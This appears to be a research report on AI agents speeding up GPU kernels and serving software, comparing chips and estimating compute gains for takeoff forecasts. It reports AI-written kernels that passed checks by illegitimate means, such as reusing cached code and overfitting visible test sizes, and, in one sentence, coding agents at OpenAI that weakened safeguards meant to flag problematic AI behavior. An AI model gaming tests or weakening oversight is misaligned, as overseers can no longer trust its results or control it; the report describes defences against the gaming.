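Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, reports a speedup of about 4 times in both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms. A speedup that large requires changes to code that accounted for at least three quarters of the original running time.

Scientific models often get little performance tuning because academic labs can't afford the engineers. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Mythos 5.1 worked on seven open-source models of proteins and DNA, ranging from 6 million to 40 billion parameters. It wrote new kernels and changed the programs to store and reuse intermediate results. On an H100, the models ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast, with a median of 1.6, and produced identical outputs. Anthropic estimates that GPU costs fell by 30–60%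 on large analyses, such as testing every possible mutation near every human gene. The work took days, and Anthropic thinks a team of engineers would have needed weeks.

These gains are for whole models, so they are better evidence about whole systems than a speedup for a single kernel. But some of the improvement came from reusing results, and the tests didn't involve the communication between thousands of chips that slows a large training run.

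Software for running popular language models is harder to speed up, though AI systems have found large gains there too, such as doubleAI's threefold improvement on vLLM. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin), published by the data and AI company Databricks, reports results for individual kernels. It describes Proteus, a system that writes a separate kernel for each input size instead of one for all sizes. Proteus's kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B, a Chinese open model, were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones available in vLLM.

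Databricks doesn't say how much faster the whole model ran. If the kernels took 20% of the running time before they were improved, even the 5.2-fold speedup would make the model only 1.19 times as fast. The one operation that the engineers describe in detail, a step of Gated DeltaNet, gained less than the headline range. On a B200, Proteus cut its time from 25 to 18 microseconds, and the largest speedup at any input size was 1.6-fold.

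An agent can avoid wasting effort on unimportant kernels by profiling the whole system first. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes a system that records where a running server spends its time, then ranks each kernel by its share of that time and the speedup that seems achievable. If a kernel takes 2% of the time, making it five times as fast saves 1.6% of the total, whereas a speedup of 1.15 times on a kernel that takes 60% saves 7.8%. With this approach, GEAK raised throughput by between 25% and 108% in tests of whole models on AMD's chips.

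### What slows a system once its kernels are fast

**Communication.** Amdahl's formula assumes that the parts of a job run one after another, but training programs send data between chips while they compute. Suppose a step has 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 80 milliseconds of communication, and the two overlap completely. The step takes 100 milliseconds. If new kernels halve the arithmetic to 50 milliseconds, the step still takes 80, because the chips have to wait for data. The step is only 1.25 times as fast, and even faster kernels wouldn't improve it. To gain more, engineers would have to send less data, use faster links or give the chips other work to do while they wait.

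**Data loading.** A training program also has to read its data from storage and prepare it. Text rarely causes a delay. The 1,000-chip training run in the earlier example processes 1.5 million tokens per second, which is about 6 megabytes per second at four bytes per token. An ordinary disk can supply that. Images and video take up far more space, and the CPUs may decode them more slowly than the accelerators use them.

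**Scheduling.** Chips sit idle between jobs and while a large job waits for enough of them to become free. Faster kernels finish each job sooner but don't fill these gaps. Better scheduling can fill some of them, as AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg does for Google's machines in general.

Faster kernels don't reduce the share of time a cluster loses to failures. A cluster that loses 20% of its time to failures and restarts would still lose about 20% after a kernel improvement, though it would get the full benefit of the improvement during the other 80%. Recovering the lost time requires different work, such as speeding up restarts and getting better at detecting faulty chips.

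Sometimes the largest gain comes from fixing a mistake elsewhere in the software that no kernel search would find, such as the debugging setting that slowed the robotics training job described earlier.

### How well do agents handle the rest of the system?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finish different kinds of research work without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18, 2026, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs and serves models.

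Agents therefore still need help with most of the serving code that researchers ask them to write. The estimate counts only tasks completed without human intervention, so the other 75% include some that succeeded with help. An earlier OpenAI report, covered in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, found that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

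The success rates are rising quickly:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures cover research tasks of all kinds. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. If researchers began assigning harder tasks, the agents may have improved by more than the table shows.

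Agents can beat experts at writing kernels, but the rate for serving code is low. One likely reason is that serving code is harder to test, because it has to work with many other programs and handle unpredictable traffic. Agents do better when researchers can turn the whole system into a measurable problem. In Kamahori and colleagues' VibeServe, for example, each version of the serving software that agents wrote had to handle only one model, one kind of hardware and one type of workload.

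Agents also help maintain systems that are already running. In November 2026, OpenAI described its Performance Factory, which uses Codex to find and fix slowdowns in ChatGPT. When an alert arrives, agents look for the cause, and their diagnosis then goes through an adversarial review. The engineers say fixing the slowdown is the hard part.

### From a fast kernel to a deployed one

Candidate kernels are now easy to write, but engineers at Databricks found that checking them limits how fast Proteus can work. Each check has to run more than once on a real GPU that is doing no other work. Adding agents to write more kernels helps little unless the company also has enough chips to test them.

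The first step is to check that the speedup is real. In Databricks' tests, one kernel seemed fast because it reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another recorded a series of launches in advance and replayed them together, while the baseline launched each one separately. A third did well on the input sizes in the visible tests but poorly on others. Li and colleagues now clear leftover code before each run, keep some tests hidden and time the winning kernels again. Their system also flags speedups that would exceed the chip's physical limits.

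Engineers then have to check the numerical accuracy of the whole model, because a kernel's rounding errors can be acceptable in one layer but grow as later layers use its output. GEAK compares the server's outputs before and after each change. In one test, AMD also ran the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found no meaningful change in accuracy. Training requires more caution, because a small error can affect every later update and may take days to show up.

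Integrating a kernel into a larger system can remove some of the gain. Proteus wrote its best Gated DeltaNet kernel for a batch of four and fixed sizes of keys and values, so the serving program has to check for those conditions and use a general kernel otherwise. If such inputs are rare, the new kernel barely speeds up the whole system. GEAK therefore tests each change inside a working server, confirms that the server is using the new kernel, and makes the change easy to undo.

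People often want to read AI-written code before deploying it. Google DeepMind lists readability as an advantage of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, because engineers can predict what the rule will do and find faults in it. Chip designers checked that the modified TPU circuit still gave correct results. Review matters even more when agents can change large parts of a system. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

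Kernels need maintenance after deployment because the best design depends, as Simpson notes, on the chip, the input sizes and the workload, and all of these change. A company with hundreds of specialized kernels may have to retest many of them whenever it updates a model or its software. Agents can reduce this work by rewriting kernels as needed. At Google, AlphaEvolve has already cut the time to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

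### Total savings at leading labs

Google's 1% reduction in training time and its recovery of 0.7% of its computing capacity are the most concrete public figures for what AI-written code has saved at a leading lab. They apply to different things, so they shouldn't be added, but even their sum is less than 2%. Both date from May 2025, when AI models were much weaker. Google may have saved far more since then by improving hundreds of other kernels, but it hasn't published a total.

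OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about how their staff use AI than about how much computing it saves. OpenAI's November report tracks lines of code, experiments and a measure of model capability. Asked hypothetically, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents. That suggests the agents are very valuable, but faster kernels may be a small part of that value. Anthropic's speedups of 50-fold or more come from a standard test, and its figures for biology models are for other people's software.

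Outsiders also can't work out the savings. They would need to know the MFU of a lab's main training runs and the number of tokens each chip serves, both before and after AI systems worked on the code. The token counts would have to be for the same model at the same speed per user. Labs have commercial reasons to keep these numbers private, because competitors could use them to estimate a lab's costs.

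## Do chips with weaker software stand to gain more?

Chips with weaker software often do stand to gain more, because their existing code makes poorer use of the hardware. Google's savings of around 1% came from systems that its engineers had tuned for years. On AMD's accelerators, the main alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs, better software has made whole systems from 1.5 to more than 100 times as fast. But the largest gains came mostly from fixing very slow early code, and after the best-documented gains, AMD's chips were level with NVIDIA's or somewhat behind.

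### Similar chips, different software

AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's B200 are nearly equal on paper:

| | AMD MI350X | NVIDIA B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak | 2,300 TFLOP/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Memory | 288 GB | 180 GB |
| Links to neighboring chips | 538 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The roofline formula gives the two chips almost the same maximum speed for any kernel. How close each chip comes to that maximum depends on software, where NVIDIA has a long lead. Its engineers have spent many years tuning libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, and outside programmers have usually written kernels for NVIDIA's chips first.

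AMD provides tools that translate CUDA code into HIP, its own kernel language. The translated code usually works, but it can be slow because it keeps design choices that suit NVIDIA's hardware. For example, NVIDIA's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's run them in groups of 64, so a kernel built around 32 can leave half of each group idle. NVIDIA's recent chips also have a circuit that loads data in the background, which kernels use to fetch four to seven tiles ahead. The MI350X has no such circuit, and loading that far ahead fills its small on-chip memory without reducing the wait for data much further. Fetching about two tiles ahead works better.

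A bigger problem arises when thousands of threads add to the same number. The MI350X has eight computing dies, each with its own cache, so the dies have to coordinate every update. The kernel can then take more than ten times as long as on a B200.

### Meta's move to AMD chips

Meta has trained recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements for users, on tens of thousands of MI350Xs. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, describe how engineers at Meta and AMD made this practical. They give no average for the starting gap, but some parts of the system were far behind:

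| Part of the system | Time relative to NVIDIA, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between chips | 2 | 1.10–1.15 |
| Table lookups, backward pass | 1.3–3.7 | 0.5–1.2 |
| Attention over users' histories, backward pass | 2 | 15–20% faster than NVIDIA |
| Matrix multiplication | not given | 1.3–1.7 |

In the attention kernel, several queries shared each set of keys and values, so many threads were adding to the same gradients. An AI agent rewrote the kernel to add up each gradient in the chip's fastest storage and write it out once. This cut the kernel's time from 32 to 14 milliseconds, and the whole model trained 25% faster.

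Engineers had already worked out that remedy and written it down as a reusable instruction for agents. The agents profile a kernel, look for a matching instruction, apply it and test the result. They succeeded on more than 80% of several dozen kernels, with nearly expert results in about a tenth of the usual development time. Agents also helped with the translation from CUDA by fixing compiler errors and writing substitutes for missing libraries. But people did much of the other work, including improving communication and matrix multiplication.

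Faster kernels accounted for only part of the gain. One model that ranks posts became 1.5 times as fast as the directly translated version. A factor of 1.26 came from using the MI350X's larger memory, mainly for bigger batches and less recomputation, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for kernels.

Across ten production recommendation models, the MI350X ended up with 101.2% of the B200's training speed on average at equal batch sizes, with individual models ranging from 82% to 130%. This doesn't mean that the two chips are equal in general. Meta ran its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000 so that it could cool them with air, while it ran the MI350Xs at 1,000 watts. Recommendation models also depend less than language models on large, regular matrix multiplications, where the MI350X was still clearly slower.

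Part of that shortfall comes from the hardware. The MI350X can't directly multiply numbers in TF32, a format that some of Meta's models use, so it uses three 16-bit multiplications instead. The rest comes from less mature libraries, which perform worst on unusual matrix sizes.

### The same agent on three kinds of chip

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* gives details only on code for AMD chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the broader Meta system behind that work, which writes kernels for NVIDIA and AMD chips and Meta's own MTIA accelerators. The system searches a tree of candidate kernels, using test results and profiles to decide which to develop further.

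Meta tested it on a convolution that its models use to summarize users' recent activity. The baselines were PyTorch's ordinary version and a common workaround that rearranges the data to use faster library code.

| Chip | Speed relative to ordinary version | Speed relative to workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
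| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

MTIA gained by far the most, as expected for a chip with few mature libraries. But AMD's chips gained less than NVIDIA's against the better baseline. A small gain can mean that the old code was good or that the new kernel was poor, and these ratios don't show which. Still, the results show that a chip with weaker software overall doesn't necessarily gain more on every operation.

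For a new chip, having a working kernel can matter more than having a fast one. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare data. If even one has no kernel for MTIA, the company may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a process that has to finish within about 100 milliseconds. *KernelEvolve* produced correct kernels for all 160 basic PyTorch operations that Meta tried on each of the three kinds of chip. These operations were simple, but such coverage lets a company run models on a chip that otherwise couldn't run them.

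### How much faster do AMD's existing kernels get?

AMD has built a larger test, which Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, used to compare eight combinations of coding agent and model. Each agent had an hour per task on an MI300X. The researchers then tried the finished kernels on input sizes that the agents hadn't seen. The ranges cover the eight combinations:

| Starting code | Tasks | Correct | Average speedup | Still correct on new sizes |
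|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton kernels | 148 | 98–100% | 1.01–1.31 | 91–99% |
| HIP kernels | 24 | 96–100% | 1.33–3.31 | 94–100% |
| Ordinary PyTorch, no kernel | 24 | 69–100% | 2.19–4.64 | 60–90% |

Most of the Triton kernels came from vLLM, so they are the best guide to software that companies use, and their gains were modest. Kernels that agents wrote from scratch were much faster than ordinary PyTorch but often depended on the exact sizes in the visible tests.

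More specialized agents can do better. In a later comparison on 44 tasks, Younesian and colleagues report that AMD's own GEAK agent made HIP kernels 9.04 times as fast on average and Triton kernels 2.75 times as fast. On four tasks from a full AMD software library, the average speedup was only 1.20 times. AMD didn't run the same tasks on NVIDIA's chips, so these results show room for improvement on AMD's hardware, but not that there is more of it than on NVIDIA's.

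### Large gains after a slow start

Measurements of whole serving systems show more dramatic improvements. All of these are for the MI355X, a liquid-cooled version of the MI350X with a higher power limit:

| Model | Period | Throughput relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | From launch to September 2026 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 days in March 2026 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Three months | up to 19 |
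| DeepSeek V4 | Under a month | over 100 |

The MiniMax result comes from vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), the Kimi result from SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, the Qwen result from SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*, and the DeepSeek result from AMD (2026).

The first version of AMD's software for DeepSeek V4 must have used less than 1% of what the chip could deliver. Over a similar period, the cost of running DeepSeek V4 on NVIDIA's GB300s fell by a factor of five. AMD's chips therefore gained far more, but mainly because they started far behind. Such a gain happens only once per model, and the first version for the next model may be slow again.

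AI agents could shorten that slow period. Together AI, which rents out accelerators and runs open models, reported in November 2026 that its agent-based compiler produced up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on an MI355X. The figure comes from the company's own tests, and engineers approved each change. It is plausible for a recent model on AMD's chips because it is close to the improvement in MiniMax-M3's serving software. It may not apply to models that engineers have already tuned for months.

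Agents also need chips to test their kernels on. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD has too few stable clusters for automated testing, which limits how much it can use AI agents for this work. But AMD's software is largely open source, so agents can read and change it.

### Chips that language models know little about

Models learn to write kernels partly from public examples, most of which are for NVIDIA's chips. To help fill this gap, *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes a collection of more than 64,000 tested HIP examples and about 40,000 Triton kernels for AMD's chips, which developers can use to train small models. The leading models can already write correct code for AMD despite the shortage. In AgentKernelArena, seven of the eight combinations got at least 89% of the translations from PyTorch to HIP right on the visible tests. The agents could compile, test and revise their code, which probably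 makes up for much of the missing training data.

Custom chips are harder for language models to program because even the documentation may be private. Without descriptions of MTIA's special instructions, the models write GPU-style code that fails to compile or gives wrong answers. Meta's engineers therefore gave KernelEvolve a library of documents and example code to search while it works. The same approach should work for any new chip whose maker is willing to write the documents.

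Agents can also build up their own notes. *AccelOpt* (2025) describes a system that optimizes kernels for Trainium, an Amazon AI chip for which little tuning advice exists. The system starts without human-written optimization rules or examples. After each round of attempts, it records what it has learned about the chip and uses that in the next round.

Huawei's Ascend chips, among the main Chinese accelerators, have a similar shortage. According to *AscendCraft* (2026), public kernels for chips of this type are far scarcer than GPU kernels, and programmers must follow strict rules about where data sits in memory and when different circuits wait for each other. Huawei's *CANN Bench* (2026) reports that developers have also lacked a shared test for AI-written Ascend kernels.

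The serving software is also less complete. vLLM runs on Ascend through a separate program that replaces large parts of the original, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that this version supports only some of the features available on NVIDIA's chips. Agents may be able to fill many of these gaps, but they have to write correct code before they can make it fast.

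### How much could this add to the world's AI compute?

The total depends on how much of the world's hardware has weak software. Let s be the share of the world's peak throughput on such chips, and let e be the useful work they do per unit of peak, relative to all other chips. If better software brought them level, total useful work would rise by this factor:

gain = 1 / (1 − s × (1 − e))

| Share of world peak (s) | e = 2/3 | e = 1/2 | e = 1/3 |
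|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 20% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

An e of two thirds fits the best evidence on AMD. If Meta's post-ranking model was about level with the B200 after becoming 1.5 times as fast, it started at about two thirds of the B200's speed. After its 7.7-fold improvement, the MI355X produced 67% as many tokens per second as a B200 on Kimi K2.5. Huawei's chips could be further behind.

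The shares in the table are assumptions, because chipmakers don't publish complete counts of the accelerators in use. But NVIDIA makes most of the world's AI GPUs, and Google has tuned its TPU software for years, so TPUs don't count as chips with weak software. If the remaining chips have a share of 10–30%, the gain would be 3–25%, and probably around 10% or less. Making NVIDIA's chips 1.2 times as fast could easily add more.

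Even that may be too high, because software can't remove every difference between chips. On Kimi K2.5, NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 racks were still about five times as fast per chip as AMD's MI355X, which was mostly tested in single servers with up to eight chips. AMD could recover some of the difference by running prefill and decode on separate chips, as it already does for another model, but software can't turn an eight-chip server into a 72-chip rack. A shortage of fast memory or a high rate of faulty chips also limits how many accelerators a chipmaker can sell, however good its software is.

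The largest chip owners have also claimed part of the gain already. Meta has tuned its MI350Xs to match its B200s on recommendation models, and over 60% of its production model types, weighted by the resources they use, are AMD-compatible. The remaining gains are more likely to go to companies that can't afford teams to do this tuning, or that depend on chips with even less mature software. For instance, a 1.5-fold improvement in the performance of Ascend chips would give a developer that uses only those chips 1.5 times as much computing, even if the world's total barely changed.

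Better software could also change which chips companies buy. Moving a model off NVIDIA chips used to take months of expert work, which discouraged companies from using alternatives that were cheaper or easier to get. If agents can do most of that work in days, companies can put those alternatives to use sooner, though the supply of chips still depends on how fast factories can make them.

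## How large could the total gain be, and how quickly could it come?

Better software could probably double the computing a leading AI company gets from its existing chips, and most of that gain could come within about six months. The thousandfold gains assumed in some discussions of takeoff are measured against code that uses almost none of the hardware.

### Where the thousandfold figures come from

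In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argue that software can keep making computers faster as transistors stop shrinking. Their main example is a program that multiplies two matrices. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, their best version ran 62,806 times as fast as four lines of plain Python.

Leiserson's (2018) lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* shows each step of a similar experiment, multiplying 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a server with 18 processor cores. The Python version took almost six hours, and the final version took 0.39 seconds.

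| Version | Speedup over the previous version | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | | 0.001% |
| The same program in C, a compiled language | 18 | 0.014% |
| Reading memory in order | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Using all 18 cores | 18 | 5.4% |
| Reusing data in fast memory | 2.3 | 12.6% |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 3.3 | 41.7% |
| Intel's own library, for comparison | 0.97 | 40.1% |

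Accelerator kernels already use nearly all of these optimizations. They are compiled, run thousands of threads, work in tiles and use the Tensor Cores. The relevant comparison for AI companies is therefore with Intel's library, and the final version was only about 4% faster.

The advantage also didn't last. Later slides from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) report the same test on a server with 5.5 times the peak speed. The old hand-tuned code took about 0.12 seconds on it, reaching only 25% of peak speed. New hand-tuned code reached 58% and ran at 1.17 times the speed of Intel's updated library.

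Early discussions of takeoff assumed a similar reserve in AI systems. In one online exchange, a participant estimated that engineers could often make a new AI system 1,000 times as fast by optimizing its code, and that buying more hardware could add another factor of 1,000. The examples included slow database queries and first-draft code written only to get a result. Another participant asked why developers wouldn't have done this work before the system reached human level.

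That objection is stronger now that companies spend billions of dollars on chips. In MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, Thompson says even small software improvements are worthwhile at the scale of Google's and Amazon's data centers. Leiserson and colleagues themselves expect gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

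Other large figures measure gains from better hardware and algorithms rather than fuller use of existing chips. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites a production-planning benchmark that was solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed about 43,000 by solving the problem with fewer operations. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines its title term as a situation in which plenty of hardware already exists when someone develops the software for powerful AI. That could happen even if all existing code were perfectly efficient.

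Better kernels that do the same arithmetic can make a program a thousand times faster only if it started below 0.1% of the chip's peak speed. Large training runs already reach 20–40% of peak. Decoding for a single user can fall below 0.5%, but memory speed limits how much of the unused capacity better kernels can recover.

### The dispute over past gains

People who study AI progress also disagree about how much this kind of work has contributed so far. In the first version of a post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimated that system-level optimization had produced a gain of up to 20 times. A reader replied that the gain was about 2 times.

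The reply relied on the MFU of large training runs. It listed five runs from 2019 to 2025, with MFU ranging from 30% for Megatron-LM on a single V100 to 55% for ByteDance's MegaScale. The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, though the number of chips grew from one to 32,000.

In February 2026, Byrnes revised the post as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), which gives two rough guesses for the gain from optimizing the code for a fixed model and set of chips. The gain might be about 20 times starting from an early, careless version of the code, and about 3 times starting many months later, after engineers have made the easy improvements. Both gains have a ceiling, because utilization can't exceed 100% and each number takes at least one bit.

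The two sides were counting different things:

| | Byrnes | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An early version of the code | Large runs that experts had already tuned |
| Chips and clusters | Fixed | Newer and larger over time |
| Lower precision | Included | Mostly excluded |
| Running models | Included, for example speculative decoding | Excluded |

By a rough calculation, the starting point explains more of the disagreement than precision does. Suppose the first version of a training program reaches 5% of the 16-bit peak and engineers raise it to 40%. That is an eightfold gain, four times the reply's estimate. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic multiplies that by about 1.7, for a total of nearly 14. The remaining factor of 1.5 could come from methods for running models or from the roughness of the guess.

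MFU can also stay flat while engineers improve efficiency. In an example from Byrnes, a company trains at 60% utilization, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because of communication delays. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%, which makes the larger cluster 1.5 times as productive, but a year-to-year comparison of MFU shows no change. Counting that 1.5-fold gain as software progress and also counting all the new chips at 60% utilization would count the same gain twice.

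If the stock of chips stopped growing, this source of losses would mostly disappear, and further optimization would show up as higher MFU. But the same ceiling would still limit utilization.

Byrnes also breaks down a much larger improvement. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with the nanochat program in 2026, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better data for 8, and optimization of the kind discussed here for only 2.5. These factors are guesses that fit the total, but they show how a very large drop in cost can include a modest gain in utilization.

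### An estimate for a leading lab

The table below is this report's own estimate of how much more computing a leading developer could get from the chips it already has. It assumes the developer uses Blackwell chips, already trains in 8-bit precision and has competent engineers. It leaves out gains from better model designs and learning algorithms, which reduce the arithmetic a model needs.

| Factor | Training: low | Middle | High | Running: low | Middle | High |
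|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Precision not yet adopted | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Serving software | | | | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Idle or lost time | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Correction for overlap | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **1.1** | **1.8** | **3.6** | **1.2** | **2.2** | **6.1** |

**Utilization.** For training, the high case is a mixture-of-experts run that goes from about 20% MFU to 50%, and the low case is a lab that has already done most of the work of raising utilization. For running models, this row covers only faster kernels, which can't add much speed once they use nearly all of the memory bandwidth.

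The training figures for precision cover a move from 8 bits to 4. In the low case, the extra training needed to make up for higher loss cancels the speedup. The high case for running models assumes the lab still stores everything in 8 bits, so switching to 4 nearly halves the data each chip has to read.

The **serving software** row covers larger batches, separate chips for prefill and decode, speculative decoding and smaller caches. NVIDIA's gains of 2.8 times or more came soon after a model's release or at high speeds per user, so 1.5 times seems more realistic for a service that is already well tuned.

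**Idle or lost time** in training means time lost to failures and restarts. For running models, the three cases correspond to raising the share of time that chips are in use to 90% from 86%, 75% and 60%, respectively.

Most of the evidence on idle time comes from less popular services, so it is weak evidence about leading labs. *ModelLess* (2026) replays a week of requests to rarely used models. Releasing a model's chips after 60 seconds without a request would free 48% of the chip time, enough to raise output by a factor of 1.9 if other work could fill all of it. Filling it would be hard, because the typical idle period lasts about a minute and each chip has to be returned to its original model about 99 times a day. Most of the idle time is in periods of over an hour, though, which are much easier to use.

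*gKSM* (2026) reports that a single model on Alibaba's on-demand service used about 20% of a chip's computing capacity even at its busiest. A model's parameters take up memory even when the model is idle, which makes it harder to fit other models on the same chip. A lab that sends most of its traffic to a few popular models has less of this problem.

A company can also get more from its chips by changing how it divides requests among them. *FleetOpt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculated the savings from using separate groups of chips for short and long texts, and from compressing some prompts so that they fit in the short-text group. On three records of real traffic, this cut the cost of chips by 6–82%, which is equivalent to doing 1.06 to 5.6 times as much work for the same spending. The comparison was with a fleet in which every chip reserves memory for the longest possible text.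 A leading lab has probably stopped doing this already, so this report's estimate doesn't use the top of the range.

### What multiplies and what overlaps

Gains in a chip's speed and in the hours it spends on useful work multiply almost exactly. A chip that works 1.5 times as fast for 1.2 times as many hours produces 1.8 times as much.

Gains from better kernels, lower precision and better serving software overlap because these methods often save the same time. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 50 users, a chip reads 140 gigabytes of parameters and 134 gigabytes of caches for every 50 tokens. Halving the size of the parameters raises output per chip by a factor of 1.34. Spreading the model over two chips and serving 100 users has the same effect, because more users share each read of the parameters. Doing both raises output per chip by a factor of 1.62, less than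 the 1.80 that comes from multiplying the two gains. The correction for overlap is larger in the high case because more of the methods save the same time.

In the high case for training, a run would go from 21% of the 16-bit peak to about 62%, not counting the time saved on failures. This is optimistic but physically possible, because NVIDIA has reached 66% with DeepSeek-V3 in a benchmark. The high case for running models assumes a lab is behind on almost everything, so it describes a smaller company, or the first weeks after a new model comes out, better than a mature service at a leading lab.

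The total gains for training and running models apply to different work, so they should not be multiplied together. Running models is becoming more important as developers do more reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used 10,500 GB300s over four weeks for this stage. If all of them worked throughout, they provided 294,000 chip-days, more than twice the 135,000 used in Beam's pretraining run. Under the middle estimates, a reinforcement learning run that spends 70% of its time generating attempts would be about 2.1 times as fast.

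### How long each step takes

AI agents have greatly shortened the search for faster code, but most other steps still take time. The durations below are also this reference's own estimates, based on the examples in earlier sections.

| Step | Likely time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find faster kernels | Days to weeks | NVIDIA's agent worked on attention for seven days |
| Check and deploy a serving kernel | Days to weeks | Tests of the whole model, then a gradual release |
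| Tune serving software for a new model | One to three months | Costs for DeepSeek V4 fell fivefold in five weeks |
| Tune training software | Three to six months | DeepSeek-V3 training sped up 1.3-fold in three months |
| Adopt lower precision for training | Six months or more | Problems can appear after trillions of tokens |
| Add the same capacity in new chips | Months to years | Depends on orders, buildings and power |

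More agents and more chips would shorten some of these steps. NVIDIA's 1.4 million GPU-hours of tests on DeepSeek R1 would take 58 days on 1,000 chips and six days on 10,000, if the tests could all run in parallel. A lab with a million chips could easily spare 10,000. But some changes depend on the results of earlier ones, so the real time would be longer.

Other delays are harder to shorten. A company can try a new serving kernel on a small share of its traffic and switch back within minutes if something goes wrong, but problems in training can take much longer to show up. Nemotron 3 Ultra's second divergence came after about 16 trillion tokens. Even at the pace of Beam's pretraining run, which processed 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, a test would need about two weeks to reach that point, and engineers might need several tests. Many labs would therefore wait for their next large model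 before changing how they train.

New models and chips also undo some of the gains from tuning. For example, MIT CSAIL's old matrix code fell from 42% of peak to 25% on a newer server. Agents that can repeat the tuning in days would keep a fleet consistently closer to its limit. For a company that replaces its main model every few months, this could matter more than a slightly higher final speed.

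### Comparison with buying chips

Doubling capacity by adding hardware takes much longer. A company with a million B200s would need another million, plus about a gigawatt of power for the chips alone. Chips it has already ordered can arrive within months, but a new data center and its power supply can take years.

Companies are adding chips anyway, so a useful way to judge a software gain is to ask how many months of ordinary growth it equals:

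months = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly growth factor)

The table uses two growth rates. One assumes a company doubles its computing capacity every year. The other is Epoch AI's estimate that compute used for large training runs has grown 4.2-fold per year. This rate is higher partly because companies have devoted more chips and time to each run.

| Software gain | Capacity doubles yearly | Training compute grows 4.2-fold yearly |
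|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (training, low) | 2 months | 1 month |
| 1.8 (training, middle) | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2.2 (running, middle) | 14 months | 7 months |
| 3.6 (training, high) | 22 months | 11 months |
| 6.1 (running, high) | 31 months | 15 months |

The middle estimates are therefore equal to roughly 5 to 14 months of hardware growth. If a lab got a 2.2-fold gain in three months while its stock of chips was doubling yearly, its capacity for running models would rise 2.6-fold in that time instead of 1.2-fold. That jump would be noticeable, but a similar gain spread over two years would be hard to distinguish from the steady improvements engineers already make.

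## How do takeoff models count these gains?

Takeoff models mostly leave out gains from using chips more fully. Better kernels seem to belong in each model's term for software progress, but researchers usually estimate that term from how much arithmetic a training run needs, which a faster kernel doesn't change. These gains are small compared with the other uncertainties in the models, though they could shift near-term forecasts by several months.

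### What FLOP-based measures miss

Researchers usually measure software progress by choosing a fixed result and tracking how many FLOP a training run needs to reach it. Changes that reduce this number include rotary embeddings, which tell a model the order of its tokens, and the filtering of training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. On ImageNet, an image recognition test, the number halved every 16 months by OpenAI's estimate and every 10 months by a later Epoch AI estimate, according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI's summary of its recent findings, *AI software progress*, still defines progress this way.

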